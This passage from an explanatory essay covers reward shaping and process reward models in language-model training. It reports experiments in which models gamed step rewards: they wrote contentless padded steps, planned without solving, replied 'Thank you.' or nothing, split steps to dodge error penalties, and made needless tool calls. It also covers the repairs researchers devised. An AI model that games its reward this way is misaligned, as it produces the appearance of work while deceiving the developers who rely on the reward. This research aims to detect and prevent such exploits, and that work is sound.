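Ng and his co-authors proved that adding such a reward does not change which policies are best. In the proof that Klassen presents, shaping lowers the long-run value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the ranking of the actions stays the same. This holds for any policy the agent follows afterwards, so nearly optimal policies remain nearly optimal. Ng and his colleagues also showed that any other change to the rewards, apart from multiplying them all by a positive number, may lead the agent to a worse policy unless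 the designers know more about the environment.

The derivation above requires that the total stay the same when an agent divides a step, while their theorem requires that the best policy stay the same when developers add a reward. Without discounting, both requirements lead to a difference of potentials.

Developers use shaping so the agent learns faster. If Φ(s) were the best return the agent could still earn from s, each mistake would show up in the reward at once, instead of at the end of the episode. Developers rarely know that number, but they can estimate it. In one experiment in the 1999 paper, an agent crossed a square grid to the opposite corner. It received a reward of −1 for each step, and one move in five went in a random direction. The potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, a rough estimate of the total reward from the remaining steps. Klassen concludes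 that potential functions are a practical way to find useful shaping rewards.

Several learning algorithms keep an estimate of how good each action is in each state. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that an agent whose starting estimates come from the potential function makes the same updates throughout training as an agent that receives the shaping rewards. On this account, shaping gives the agent a better first guess about how to reach the goal it already had.

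### Discounting and final states

With a discount factor below 1, a cycle can earn shaping reward. An agent that returns to state s after k steps has collected (γᵏ − 1)Φ(s). If the potential is minus the distance to the goal, as in the grid experiment, this amount is positive. For example, with Φ(s) = −10 and γ = 0.9, a two-step loop earns 1.9.

The agent still gains nothing overall, because the loop delays its later rewards. If the final state has a potential of zero, going from s to the goal earns 10 in shaping reward. If the agent loops first, it earns 1.9 and then 0.81 × 10, for the same total of 10.

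With discounting, splitting an action changes the total because each added step discounts the final reward again. With γ = 0.9, a final reward of 1 contributes 0.9 to the return of a two-step answer and 0.81 to that of a three-step answer. The agent therefore has a reason to merge steps. Potential-based shaping does not remove this incentive, but developers could remove it by setting γ to 1 or by discounting for elapsed time instead of the number of steps.

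The potential of a final state does not cancel. Suppose a customer-service agent can end an episode by resolving a complaint, which is worth 10, or by passing it to a colleague, which is worth 8. If its developers give the resolved state a potential of 1 and the passed-on state a potential of 5, then without discounting the totals become 11 and 13, minus a starting potential that is the same for both, so the agent learns to pass complaints on. Developers avoid this by setting the potential of every final state to zero. If every episode is certain to end and there is no discounting, any other shared value also works, since it adds the same amount to every total. Time limits can cause a similar problem if training stops an episode midway and leaves the last potential in the total, because the agent can then gain by being in a state with high potential when time runs out.

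### No preference about the route

If detours don't change the total reward, the choice of route doesn't either. Suppose two agents handle the same refund. One verifies the customer's identity, pays the refund and sends a confirmation. The other pays first, then verifies and confirms. If the state records only which tasks are complete, both agents start and finish in the same states. Without discounting, they get the same total under every potential function, even though the second agent paid someone who might have been an impostor.

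*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a reward trivial if every policy has the same expected return under it. A potential-based reward is trivial when the final potentials are zero, because the rewards in every complete episode add up to −Φ(s₀), the negative of the starting state's potential. If the agent's original reward depends only on the result, adding a potential-based reward at each step may help the agent reach that result sooner, but cannot also reward it for using good means.

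Developers could try to avoid this limit by including the agent's history in the state. In another of the 1999 experiments, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, so the state included which flags it had collected. For an agent that runs on a language model, the state could be the entire conversation. The agent that paid first would then finish in a different state, and developers could assign that state a lower potential.

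But if all final potentials are zero, the difference between the two agents disappears by the end of the episode. If they are not zero, the undiscounted total is the potential of the complete record minus that of the starting state. The agent then receives a judgement of the whole trajectory in parts, and someone still has to decide how to score the complete record.

Another option is to give up full indifference and penalise bad conduct directly. A penalty of 5 for each refund before verification would separate the two agents. However, an agent that planned to make three such refunds could merge them into one and incur the penalty only once. A penalty for each dollar refunded before verification would work better. Like the toll, it stays the same when the agent splits or merges the same payments, but it still penalises the improper route. This approach needs a suitable unit of measurement,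 and misleading a customer has no obvious one.

Any reward that favours some means over others can favour the wrong ones. Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. They proved that, if the agent may use any policy, including ones that choose actions at random, two reward functions are hackable unless they rank all policies in the same order or one of them is trivial, meaning that it values all policies equally. A penalty for paying before verification is not trivial, so if it ranks policies even slightly differently from how the developers would, some change in the agent's behaviour would raise its reward while making the behaviour worse.

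This is a demanding standard, as they acknowledge, because a single pair of policies is enough to make two rewards hackable, even if training would never lead from one policy to the other. They also showed that any finite set of policies has useful rewards that are not hackable. The practical risk therefore depends on which policies training can reach.

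## How language models exploited step rewards, and the repairs

The equation example used invented scores, but language models in training have raised their step rewards in several of the ways it describes. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. If a model's step reward rises while its share of correct answers falls, the model is exploiting the reward.

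### Empty steps and a return of 146

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, tested whether step scores could improve on a reward for correct answers alone. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model with 1.5 billion parameters. A correct final answer earned 5 points. In one version of the training, a PRM also gave each reasoning step up to 1 point, and the model received the plain sum of those scores.

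The model learned to write more steps. When asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, it wrote steps such as "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers" and "Solve" without doing any of the mathematics, and the PRM scored them 0.98, 0.97 and 0.93. Later steps shrank to a single word or an emoji. Their scores fell too, but the step "nothing" still scored 0.13. The answer's return was 146.42. Since no step can score more than 1, the answer must have had well over a hundred steps, and the 5 points for being correct made little difference to the return.

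The PRM's training labels help explain these scores. Another model continued each partial solution eight times, and the latest step was labeled correct if any continuation reached the right answer. An empty step rarely ruins a solution, so this method would tend to label it correct. By that standard, "Understand pattern" deserved a high score. The mistake was to give that score as a reward again at every step, as if each one had brought the solution closer.

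The table shows how often each version of the model solved competition problems from the MATH collection when it always chose the most likely next token. Clip and Delta are repairs that Gao's group devised.

| Reward in training | Correct answers on MATH |
|---|---|
| None (the model before this training) | 24.90% |
| Correct final answer only | 30.58% |
| Final answer plus the sum of the step scores | 11.16% |
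| Final answer plus step scores with Clip | 30.30% |
| Final answer plus step scores with Delta | 30.68% |
| Final answer plus step scores with Clip and Delta | 31.44% |

The 11.16 per cent figure comes from the first of five passes through the training questions, because accuracy deteriorated in the later ones. Rescaling the scores only delayed the problem, and accuracy fell from 29.66 per cent after the second pass to 12.36 per cent after the fifth. When a learned model scored each answer once, as a whole, accuracy was 30.57 per cent, almost the same as with a reward for the final answer alone. A learned score therefore caused the damage only when the model could collect it repeatedly.

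Gao and colleagues also tested two common remedies for long answers. They made three variants of a correct solution by adding nonsense steps at the end, repeating a step from the middle, or repeating the last sentence. A fixed penalty for each step could still leave all three variants with a higher return than the original. Dividing the total reward by the number of steps failed when they repeated the last sentence enough times. Both remedies had the same weaknesses in the equation example.

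Clip sets a threshold, η, and gives each step the reward

min(score − η, 0).

With a threshold of 0.9, for example, a step that scores 0.98 earns nothing and a step that scores 0.20 loses 0.70. The model can no longer gain by adding steps, however well they score. But under Clip, it can still reduce its penalty by merging weak steps. A step that scores 0.6 loses 0.3, but if it is split into two steps with the same score, they lose 0.6 in total.

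Delta subtracts the next step's score from the current one. If an answer has K steps with the scores p₁, p₂, …, p_K, the rewards are

- p_k − p_{k+1} for each step before the last two,
- p_{K−1} for the second-to-last step, and
- 0 for the last step, which the reward for the final answer already covers.

The total telescopes:

(p₁ − p₂) + (p₂ − p₃) + … + (p_{K−2} − p_{K−1}) + p_{K−1} = p₁.

Suppose the steps before the last one score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8. Their rewards are 0.3, −0.2 and 0.8, for a total of 0.9. If the model inserts a copied line that scores 1.0 after the second step, the rewards become 0.3, −0.4, 0.2 and 0.8, and the total is still 0.9. Every score after the first cancels out, as the potentials do in reward shaping, so extra steps in the middle cannot change the total.

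The same cancellation works from any point in the answer. The rewards from step k onwards add up to p_k, so a step's credit depends on its own score and the final answer, but not on how many steps follow it. With a plain sum, each empty step also raised the credit of every step before it.

Delta resembles potential-based shaping but takes the difference between steps in the opposite direction. Its total depends on the score of the first step, which the model writes itself, so the theorem about best policies does not cover it. A model could still gain up to 1 point by opening with a line that scores well, compared with 5 points for a correct answer. An empty step can also earn credit of its own under Delta. Clip reduces that credit to zero, which may be why the two repairs did best together.

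The repairs prevented the collapse but improved accuracy only slightly over rewarding correct final answers alone. With both repairs, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 0.86 percentage points higher than with that reward alone. Gao's group repeated the comparison on five other models, some with 7 billion parameters. Four gained less than 0.7 points on MATH and one lost 0.42. The gains were mostly larger when the models sampled their answers at random instead of always choosing the most likely token.

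### The lowest score, and answers with one step or none

A better scorer would not necessarily have prevented the collapse. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained their PRM on a public set of solutions whose steps people had marked right or wrong. The PRM scored slightly higher than any earlier one in the results for ProcessBench, a standard test of finding the first error in a solution, but training on the sum of its scores still failed.

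An answer from the training shows why. Asked about rotating a complex number, the model wrote three steps of planning and then six of solution. The PRM gave four of the solution steps negative scores. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step with its own reward plus all the later ones, so the planning steps received 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82. All six solution steps received negative credit, including the first, which the PRM had scored as sound, because mistakes came after it. Training therefore made planning more likely and solving less likely, although the PRM had judged most of the individual steps sensibly.

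Training on the sum of the step scores taught the model to plan and then stop. Planning steps scored well because they are easy to get right, and the sum let the model skip the steps where it was more likely to make mistakes. Training collapsed after 25 updates. By the 80th update, a model with 7 billion parameters averaged about 30 per cent on five sets of mathematics problems, down from 39.5 per cent before training.

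Cheng's group replaced the sum with the lowest score. A wrong step can invalidate a whole solution, and developers who use a PRM to choose among finished answers already tend to rank them by their lowest-scoring step. Under the minimum rule, every step up to and including the lowest-scoring one is credited with the lowest score, and later steps receive 0. If three steps score 0.9, −0.5 and 0.8, the first two receive −0.5 because the first led to the second, and the third receives 0 because it cannot change the minimum.

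The rule needs only a small change to existing software. Each score rᵢ is multiplied by a weight,

e^(−rᵢ/T) ÷ (e^(−r₁/T) + e^(−r₂/T) + … + e^(−rₙ/T)),

and the program then adds up the results as before. The lower the score, the larger its weight. The number T sets how sharply the weights differ. At the value that Cheng and colleagues used, 0.1, the −0.5 in the example receives more than 99.99 per cent of the weight, so the sum is almost exactly the minimum.

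With this rule and no information about correct answers, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 49.3 per cent, compared with 48.3 per cent for a model that learned only from correct answers. Runs with step scores needed about 30 per cent as many updates to reach the same accuracy on one test set. These results are for the best saved version of each model. At about the 270th update, the model trained only on step scores began exploiting the step reward in another way, and its accuracy fell sharply while its step reward continued to rise.

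The model had learned to avoid the mathematics altogether by replying "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or by sending an empty answer. The PRM reads from left to right, so its score for a step doesn't depend on whether anything follows. A polite phrase contains no error, so it scored well, and when it was the whole answer, there was no worse step to lower the minimum. The rule had removed the reward for adding steps, but the model could still avoid the risk of a low score by not attempting hard problems.

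In another version of the training, the model learned to put its whole answer into one very long step, which left the PRM no separate steps to judge. Training algorithms such as GRPO subtract an average, called a baseline, from each answer's reward. This version subtracted the average reward per step once for every step, so answers with more steps lost more. If two answers both have a total of 0.6 and the average reward per step is 0.1, an answer with two steps keeps 0.4, while an answer with five keeps only 0.1. The minimum rule itself does not favour answers with fewer steps in this way. The baseline calculation, which is separate from scoring the mathematics, had reintroduced a penalty for each step. Cheng's group removed the penalty by calculating the baseline over tokens instead of steps.

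To stop the empty answers, they supplied the correct answers to about 800 of the 8,000 training problems and rewarded the model for matching them. This version had the best average of any, 53.3 per cent. An empty reply may satisfy a PRM, but it fails any check against a known answer, and checking a tenth of the problems was apparently enough to remove the model's incentive to give such replies. The version that summed the step rewards still collapsed just as early when the model was also rewarded for correct answers.

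It also did not rule out every other exploit. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores while training a different 7-billion-parameter model, training was stable for 360 updates and then collapsed within five. By then the model had begun to write long, repetitive answers that ended correctly. The program that checked the final answers passed them, and the PRM did not penalize the repetition, which its training examples had not included. Cheng's group tried to detect the repetition and count those answers as wrong, but the model learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed.

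### A faulty step cut into small correct ones

In the experiments so far, the models added, omitted or merged steps. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the case closest to tax splitting, in which a model did much the same work but moved the boundaries between its steps.

One group of researchers wanted to save the useful part of failed solutions. In a sample of 3,000 wrong answers, 88 per cent had at least one correct step before the first error, and on average the correct opening made up 34 per cent of the steps. To test whether these openings were worth keeping, the researchers had a model attempt 30 competition problems 32 times each. The model failed some problems every time, but on eight of these it reached the right answer at least once when it continued from the correct opening of a failed attempt. Part of that success may come from the extra tries, since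 the model made 32 attempts from each opening. But an ordinary outcome reward would have discouraged those openings along with the errors that followed.

Liu's group therefore used a PRM only to find the first error. The model labeled its steps "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on, and a program divided the answer at each label. The first step with a PRM score below 0.8 counted as the first error. In a correct answer, every token received a value of 1. In a wrong answer, the tokens before the first error received 0.5 and the rest received 0. The program then subtracted the average for all answers to the same question.

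This design does not add up step scores, so the model could not raise its reward by writing a hundred empty steps, as Gao's model did. It could still gain credit by splitting its text into shorter steps. Suppose a wrong answer contains a faulty step of 100 tokens, with the mistake in the last 20. If the group average is 0.3, all 100 tokens receive a credit of −0.3. If the model writes the same text as five steps of 20 tokens, the first four pass the check, so their 80 tokens receive 0.5 − 0.3, or +0.2, and only the last 20 receive −0.3.

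George had a similar reason to keep his transfer to Newco separate from his sale to Isabella, because joining the steps would have made his whole gain taxable. In both cases a flaw in one part counts against the whole unit, so there is an incentive to make the unit smaller.

The number of steps in a 4-billion-parameter model's answers rose steeply during this training, an effect Liu and colleagues call step inflation. In one example, the model had to find two unknown numbers in a pair of functions. It wrote 26 steps, while a model trained with the repaired reward wrote four, and both reached the correct answer. Most of the extra steps come from splitting up algebra that the other model did in a few large steps and giving nearly every line its own number. But the thirteenth step repeats the sixth almost word for word, and the second only announces what the model needs to find.

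The repair leaves a buffer of text just before the first error unrewarded. Liu's group tried buffers of 200 tokens, a tenth of the answer's length, and the number of tokens in the question, and the last worked best. They reason that newly separated steps sit close to the error, so most fall inside the buffer and receive no reward. With the repair, the model's answers had substantially fewer steps.

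The buffer weakens the incentive to split steps but does not remove it. Suppose the correct opening is 200 tokens long and the buffer is 60, so the first 140 tokens earn a reward. If the model splits the faulty step and moves the boundary 80 tokens later, the opening becomes 280 tokens long and the first 220 earn a reward. The rewarded part grows by 80 tokens, as it would without a buffer, but 60 of those tokens were already in the correct opening and only 20 belong to the new small steps. Training therefore does little to reinforce splitting. A model that writes small steps from the beginning could still benefit, as long as the opening is longer than the buffer.

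| Training of the 4-billion-parameter model | Average over eight sets of problems |
|---|---|
| None | 20.2% |
| Correct final answer only (GRPO) | 33.7% |
| Whole correct opening rewarded | 34.4% |
| Buffer of a tenth of the answer | 34.5% |
| Buffer of 200 tokens | 34.9% |
| Buffer as long as the question | 35.4% |

The exploit made the answers longer but, unlike the one in Gao's experiment, did not push accuracy below what rewarding the final answer alone could achieve. Part of the small advantage may come from Liu's method leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. GRPO without that division averaged 34.0 per cent, only 0.4 points behind the version with step inflation.

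The exploit probably did so little harm because the reward was small. However the model divided a wrong answer, no token in it could receive more than half the reward of a token in a correct one. When Liu's group raised the reward for a correct opening from 0.5 to 0.9, with the buffer in place, the average fell to 33.0 per cent, below ordinary GRPO. Limiting the total reward a model can get from its steps may therefore matter as much as the rule for dividing them.

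Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the weakness remains because their method still relies on markers that the model writes itself. The best buffer length may also differ between tasks, and they call for a more principled solution. Developers could instead set the boundaries themselves, for example after a fixed number of tokens. The model could not move those boundaries, but they would often fall in the middle of a sentence or calculation, where it is hard to judge whether the step is correct.

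### Step markers that nearly vanished

A model that controls its step markers can also stop writing them. In *ExpRL*, Xiang, Setlur and colleagues (2026) used step rewards to prepare a model for later training on final answers. A second copy of the model compared the solution so far with a reference solution and scored it from 1 to 5, and a program converted the score to a scale from 0 to 1. Each step began and ended at "###", a heading mark that the model used at least once in 98.3 per cent of its answers before training.

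The reward for each step after the first was the change in the judge's score, as in the rule that is unaffected by splitting. The first step's reward was its own score minus the score of the complete answer. For example, scores of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 give rewards of −0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The rewards in any answer add up to zero, because the first cancels the sum of the later changes, so the model could not raise the total by adding or removing markers.

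The markers still nearly disappeared, and after training many answers contained one or none. The developers had also set a limit of 16,384 tokens and gave a reward of 0 to any answer that exceeded it. During training the answers grew longer until they began to hit the limit, then became much shorter. In a separate run without the limit, the number of markers continued to vary.

Xiang and colleagues conclude that the loss of markers came mainly from the interaction between the step reward and the length limit. This is plausible, but the run without the limit also used a different model, so it cannot show whether the limit or the model made the difference. It is also unclear whether the model merged its steps or wrote similar steps without headings. The reward is much the same either way, because an answer counted as one step receives its own score minus that same score, which is zero, so the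 judge's score no longer has any effect.

The model's performance in mathematics did not suffer. After the later training on final answers, it solved 63.41 per cent of the problems from a 2026 competition, compared with 58.75 per cent for a model trained on final answers in both stages. But the step reward was not clearly better than a single graded score. A version in which the judge rated the complete answer once did better on three of the four sets of problems. If the markers were disappearing, there were fewer and fewer steps to score, which may have limited any advantage from the step reward.

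### Agents that call too many tools

A language model agent's tool calls are easier to count than its reasoning steps, because the model cannot add a call just by writing a new heading. It can still make calls that the task does not need.

In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to answer chemistry questions using calculators, property predictors and databases. Each question came with a reference list of the tool calls that would solve it, 3.15 on average. The agent received one reward at the end of the episode, but a program calculated that reward from the steps by comparing the agent's calls with the list.

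One version of the reward measured recall, the share of the necessary tools that the agent had used. Extra calls never lower recall, and an agent that is unsure which tool it needs can raise it by trying more of them. When rewarded for recall alone, the agent made 18.3 calls per question, almost six times as many as the questions required. Even a single reward at the end of the episode can therefore encourage padding if its formula counts useful steps and ignores useless ones.

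The repair was to take precision into account as well. Precision is the share of the agent's calls that were necessary, and the F1 score combines the two measures:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Suppose a question needs three tools and the agent calls 18, including the right three. Its recall is 1, but its precision is one sixth, which gives an F1 score of about 0.29. Dariani and colleagues convert their scores to a scale from −1 to 1, so the agent would earn the full reward of 1 for recall but about −0.43 for F1.

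The reward also depends on how the program counts calls. If it lists only the names of the tools the agent used, ten calls to the same tool count as one, so repeats don't lower the reward. A stricter version counts every call and checks its arguments, so repetition lowers the precision. But this version needs a reference list for each question, and an agent that finds a different but equally good sequence of calls loses reward for departing from the list.

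Developers can also restrict which calls earn reward. With a penalty-only check, a bad call loses reward and a good one earns none, as with Clip. The agent cannot gain reward by making extra calls, but the easiest way to avoid every penalty is to do nothing, so the check has to accompany a reward for finishing the task. Developers can also give no reward for read-only calls, which look up information without changing anything. The customer-service agent would then gain nothing by opening the same customer's record ten times. It would also earn no reward for verifying the customer's identity, so the reward for the refund would have to depend on whether the agent had done so.

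### Splitting, merging and padding

Only one of these exploits, which are often grouped together as reward hacking, is clearly splitting. A simple test for splitting is to keep the work the same, move only the boundaries between steps, and see whether the reward changes. Liu's model gained in this way, because the same correct lines earned a reward when they were in a separate step from the mistake but not when they shared a step with it. Even in this case, the longer answers included some repetition.

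Gao's model and the chemistry agent both padded their work, the model with steps that did no work and the agent with calls that its questions did not need. The repetitive answers that ended one of Cheng's runs were similar, except that they were correct and the model earned its reward for the final result. Strictly speaking, the answer with a return of 146 is not step inflation, because moving the boundaries between steps would not turn "nothing" into a step in a calculation, and the model was not dividing the same work into more steps.

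Cheng's model merged its steps when each one carried a penalty, as house buyers would merge purchases if the tax on each included a large fixed fee. The missing markers in Xiang's experiment may be another case of merging. The model that planned without solving instead left out the part of the work where it was likely to lose reward, and the polite replies left out the work entirely.

The two exploits need different repairs. Delta and the minimum rule both stop a model from earning more by adding empty steps that score well. Neither directly addresses the exploit in Liu's experiment, because that reward never added the scores together. The model exploited a rule under which one error disqualified everything in the same step, and any such rule gives a model a reason to put its errors in steps of their own. A perfect method for drawing step boundaries would not have stopped the chemistry agent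 from making 18 calls.

It is uncertain how far these findings apply to larger systems. The models in these experiments had between 1.5 billion and 8 billion parameters, and Gao and colleagues list model size as a limitation of their work. They demonstrated the empty steps only on their smallest model. Most of the models trained on mathematics also came from Alibaba's Qwen family, so they may share habits, such as frequent use of headings, that affect how they divide their work.

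Larger models could be less prone to these exploits or more so. A model that solves most problems correctly has less to gain from step scores, and in Gao's experiments the stronger models generally changed less with training of any kind. But a more capable model may also find exploits that a small one would never produce by chance, such as a false argument that the scorer rates highly. The scorers were small too, and a larger one might detect empty steps. Adding up positive step scores rewards extra steps whatever the model's size, but these experiments cannot show how quickly a larger model would discover this, or whether a better scorer would catch it first.

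## What one reward per episode costs in learning

Developers could remove most of these exploits by rewarding only the final result instead of each step. The agent would then have to work out from a single number which of its steps had helped, a difficulty researchers call the credit assignment problem.

Suppose a task consists of ten choices between left and right, and it succeeds only if all ten are correct. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sequences. If the agent learns only whether a sequence passed, a failure rules out just that sequence and does not show whether one choice was wrong or all ten. An agent that never repeats a sequence needs about 512 attempts on average and may need all 1,024. With a verdict on each choice, it needs at most two attempts, because the first shows which choices to reverse. Even if the checker reports only the first mistake, the agent needs at most 11.

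A single number can also give the agent much more information than pass or fail. Suppose the agent makes ten choices between left and right, then learns how many were correct. It chooses left every time and scores 4. It then changes only the first choice, and the score rises to 5 if the change was correct or falls to 3 if it was wrong. After testing nine choices this way, it can work out the tenth from the original score, so it succeeds by the eleventh attempt. An extra choice adds one attempt to this search, but it doubles the number of sequences to try if the agent learns only whether it passed.

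### Outcomes that add up

Researchers had generally assumed that learning from outcomes is much harder than learning from steps. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that the difference can be modest when the outcome is the sum of the step rewards. They considered an agent that learns from a fixed set of recorded trajectories, which show every step but only the total reward. Their method splits the records in two. It uses the first half to find the step rewards whose sums best match the recorded totals. It then fills in those estimates on the second half and runs a standard algorithm for step rewards. With n trajectories, using estimates adds an error of roughly

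√(H³C ÷ n),

leaving out a factor that grows slowly with the number of reward functions the method considers. If C stays the same, a task twice as long needs about eight times as many trajectories for the same accuracy. Growth of this kind, as a fixed power of H, is called polynomial. Under exponential growth, every additional step multiplies the number again.

The number C measures how well the records cover the behaviour the agent might learn. It is the largest ratio between how often a policy takes some action in some state and how often the records contain that action in that state. If the records of the ten-choice task come from random choices, each correct choice appears in half of them, so C is 2 for the correct policy. The complete correct sequence appears in one record in 1,024, so the ratio for whole sequences is 1,024. A simpler analysis would depend on this larger ratio, and Jia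 and colleagues' main achievement was to prove that the smaller one is enough. They also assumed that the true reward function is among those the method considers.

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) asked the same question about an agent that gathers its own data in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*. Their coverage condition requires an environment in which a single dataset could cover every policy the agent might try. Under that condition, and with suitable candidate functions, learning from totals takes about H times as many episodes as a comparable algorithm needs with step rewards. The two-stage method for recorded data can fail here, because an agent that first estimates the step rewards and then explores according to them may never visit the places that would correct its estimates. Their algorithm therefore estimates the rewards and the value of each action together.

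They also found that learning from only the total reward can take far more episodes than learning from a reward for each step, even when an episode has just two steps and the agent knows exactly how the environment works. In their example, the rewards depend on d features of the agent's situation and action. The number of episodes needed grows roughly as d² with step rewards but exponentially in d with only the total, so long episodes are not the only source of difficulty. This result is compatible with the first one only if coverage in these environments is exponentially poor. The step-reward algorithm still succeeds because it exploits the mathematical form of the rewards and doesn't need good coverage.

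Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, returned to recorded data and determined more exactly how many trajectories an agent needs if it sees only noisy totals. When coverage is good, it needs on the order of H⁴/ε² trajectories to come within ε of the best policy's return. They proved that this number is sufficient and that, apart from logarithmic factors, no method can manage with fewer in the worst case. Up to constants that depend on how people compare trajectories, the same rate holds if the agent learns only which of two trajectories a person preferred.

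A rough calculation shows where the fourth power comes from. If each of the H steps can earn up to 1, the total lies between 0 and H, and a noisy label can be wrong by about H. Averaging over n trajectories reduces the uncertainty about one step's effect to about H/√n. An agent that misjudges all H steps by that much loses about H²/√n, so keeping the loss below ε takes about H⁴/ε² trajectories.

For step labels, Ren and Xie cite an earlier lower bound of H³/ε² and conclude that learning from a single label per episode takes H times as many trajectories. Doubling the length of a task would then require 16 times as many trajectories instead of eight. This comparison uses the worst known environment for each kind of label. Their own hard example is a fixed chain with two actions at each step, where a step label can be wrong by at most 1. The same rough calculation gives H²/ε² for step labels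 on that chain, so a single label would require H² times as many trajectories there.

### When every step must succeed

Ren and Xie also considered tasks like the original ten-choice one, in which a trajectory earns 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise. They proved that for any method that learns from n recorded trajectories, there is a task on which it falls short of the best policy, on average, by at least

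¼ × (1 − n ÷ 2^(H−1)).

Keeping the shortfall below one eighth therefore takes more than 2^(H−2) trajectories, which is 256 for ten steps and about 281 trillion for fifty. Coverage is good in these tasks, with C at most 2. This does not contradict the result for recorded totals, because here the outcome is not a sum of per-step rewards.

To measure how much information an outcome loses, they take two candidate reward functions and calculate

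κ = total squared difference between their step rewards ÷ squared difference between the outcomes they predict,

with both quantities averaged over the records. They use the pair of candidates that gives the largest ratio. In the ten-choice task with random records, κ is 1 if the outcome is the number of correct choices. If the outcome is pass or fail, κ is 5,120. Two candidates that disagree about all ten choices have a difference of 10 in their step rewards, yet they predict different outcomes for only two of the 1,024 sequences. Outcomes that are neither sums nor strict pass-or-fail verdicts can still allow polynomial learning if κ is small, provided that the outcome has a structure suited to step-by-step planning and that such planning also preserves the differences between step rewards.

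| Source | Setting | Trajectories needed with step rewards | Trajectories needed with the outcome alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and Xie | Recorded data, outcome is a sum | At least H³/ε² | About H⁴/ε² |
| Chen and colleagues | New data, good coverage, outcome is a sum | About H²/ε² | About H³/ε² |
| Chen and colleagues | Two steps, rewards depend on d features | About d²/ε² | Exponential in d |
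| Ren and Xie | Recorded data, every step must succeed | One, in the ten-choice task | On the order of 2^H |

The powers of H in the first two rows are not directly comparable, because the total reward can reach H in the first row but only 1 in the second.

### Checks at intervals

Developers can also check the work at a few points along the way. Suppose a checker reports after the fifth choice whether the first five were all correct. The agent finds those five within 32 attempts, keeps them, and needs at most 31 more to find the other five. This one extra check reduces the maximum from 1,024 attempts to 63.

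Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, analysed where to place such checks in factories and in AI reasoning. In this model, each later step blurs the difference between a good earlier step and a bad one. At most a share η of the statistical difference survives each step, so after k further steps at most ηᵏ is left. If the original difference has size Δ², then n outcomes can reveal the quality of a step only if it lies within about

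ln(nΔ²) ÷ ln(1/η)

steps of the end. With a million outcomes and Δ² = 0.1, that distance is about 110 steps if η is 0.9, but only 32 if η is 0.7. A task of 100 steps with the lower figure would need at least three checks, which divide it into intervals of 25 steps.

Even spacing is best if every step blurs the difference equally. Otherwise, the checks should be closer together where more information is lost. In a simulated process with 20 steps and three checks, even spacing reduced the worst-case error by 40 to 47 per cent compared with other schedules. But the saving in checks is smaller than these examples suggest. To keep the number of trajectories from growing exponentially, the number of checks must grow at least in proportion to H/log H, nearly as fast as the number of steps, H.

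This analysis applies only where later steps blur the difference. It doesn't apply to the ten-choice task, where a wrong first choice always causes failure and learning is slow because success is rare. Where the blurring is strong, a step that can't be judged from the outcome also has little effect on it. In the example with η = 0.9, a step 110 places from the end changes the chance of success by at most about 0.05 percentage points. Many such effects can add up, but a developer who cares only about the result loses little by misjudging any one of them. Checking a step is more valuable when the step matters for its own sake, such as verifying a customer's identity before paying a refund.

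### Where language models depart from the theory

In all these comparisons, the step labels may contain random errors, but they are right on average, and together they determine the outcome the developers want. A PRM supplies only an estimate, and Gao's model learned less from the sum of such estimates than from final answers alone. More data would not have helped, because the PRM consistently gave empty steps high scores. The theorems measure how much developers lose by giving up step labels that are right on average, but developers seldom have such labels.

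Some developers label each step using the outcomes of solutions continued from it, as in the training of Gao's PRM. Jia and colleagues proved that the right quantity to reward is the advantage, the expected return after an action minus the average return expected from the state before it. Rewarding the expected return instead can lead to a worse policy. When a language model adds a line to its answer, the advantage is the change in its chance of success, so their result supports the rule in the equation example under which splitting made no difference.

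Coverage is another difficulty, because the favourable result for recorded data depends on many trajectories passing through the same state. A language model's state is normally the whole text so far, so two answers that differ in one early word never share a state again. If the state in the ten-choice task includes all the earlier choices, the correct last step appears in only one random record in 1,024, and C rises from 2 to 1,024. The theorem still holds, but the number of trajectories it requires now grows exponentially with H. Emadi places long reasoning outside the theorem's favourable range for this reason. Treating different wordings of the same argument as one state would improve coverage, but someone would have to decide which wordings are equivalent.

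Outcome rewards are also more useful for language models than the worst cases suggest, because training usually starts with a model that already chooses better than at random. A model that gets each of ten choices right 90 per cent of the time passes in 35 per cent of its attempts. Attempts with the correct first choice pass 39 per cent of the time, and those with the wrong one never pass, so over many attempts an outcome reward reinforces the correct choice. A model can also correct its own errors, so its answer to a mathematical problem may be right despite a mistake that would have ruined the ten-choice task.

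These advantages help explain why training on final answers worked well in the mathematics experiments, where the models could already solve some of the problems. The advantages weaken as tasks get longer. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time and cannot repair mistakes would complete a 100-step task about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99 per cent accuracy per step, it would succeed 37 per cent of the time. An outcome reward may therefore be adequate for improving an already competent agent but nearly useless for making an agent competent in the first place.

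### Step rewards inside GRPO

In *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, Sullivan and Koller (2025) proved that GRPO with an outcome reward is mathematically equivalent to a form of GRPO with process rewards, which challenges the assumption that outcome-only training lacks step rewards. The steps in this equivalent version are stretches of text that several answers share from the beginning.

In the earlier GRPO example, two of the eight answers were correct and received a credit of +1.73 each, while the other six received −0.58 each. Suppose four of the eight, including both correct ones, open with the same line. Training applies all four credits to that line, for a total of about +2.31, or +0.58 per answer. This is the same as if a PRM had scored the line 0.5, because half the answers that begin with it are correct, and GRPO had compared that score with the group average of 0.25. Once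 an answer diverges from all the others, the rest of its text receives the credit for its own outcome.

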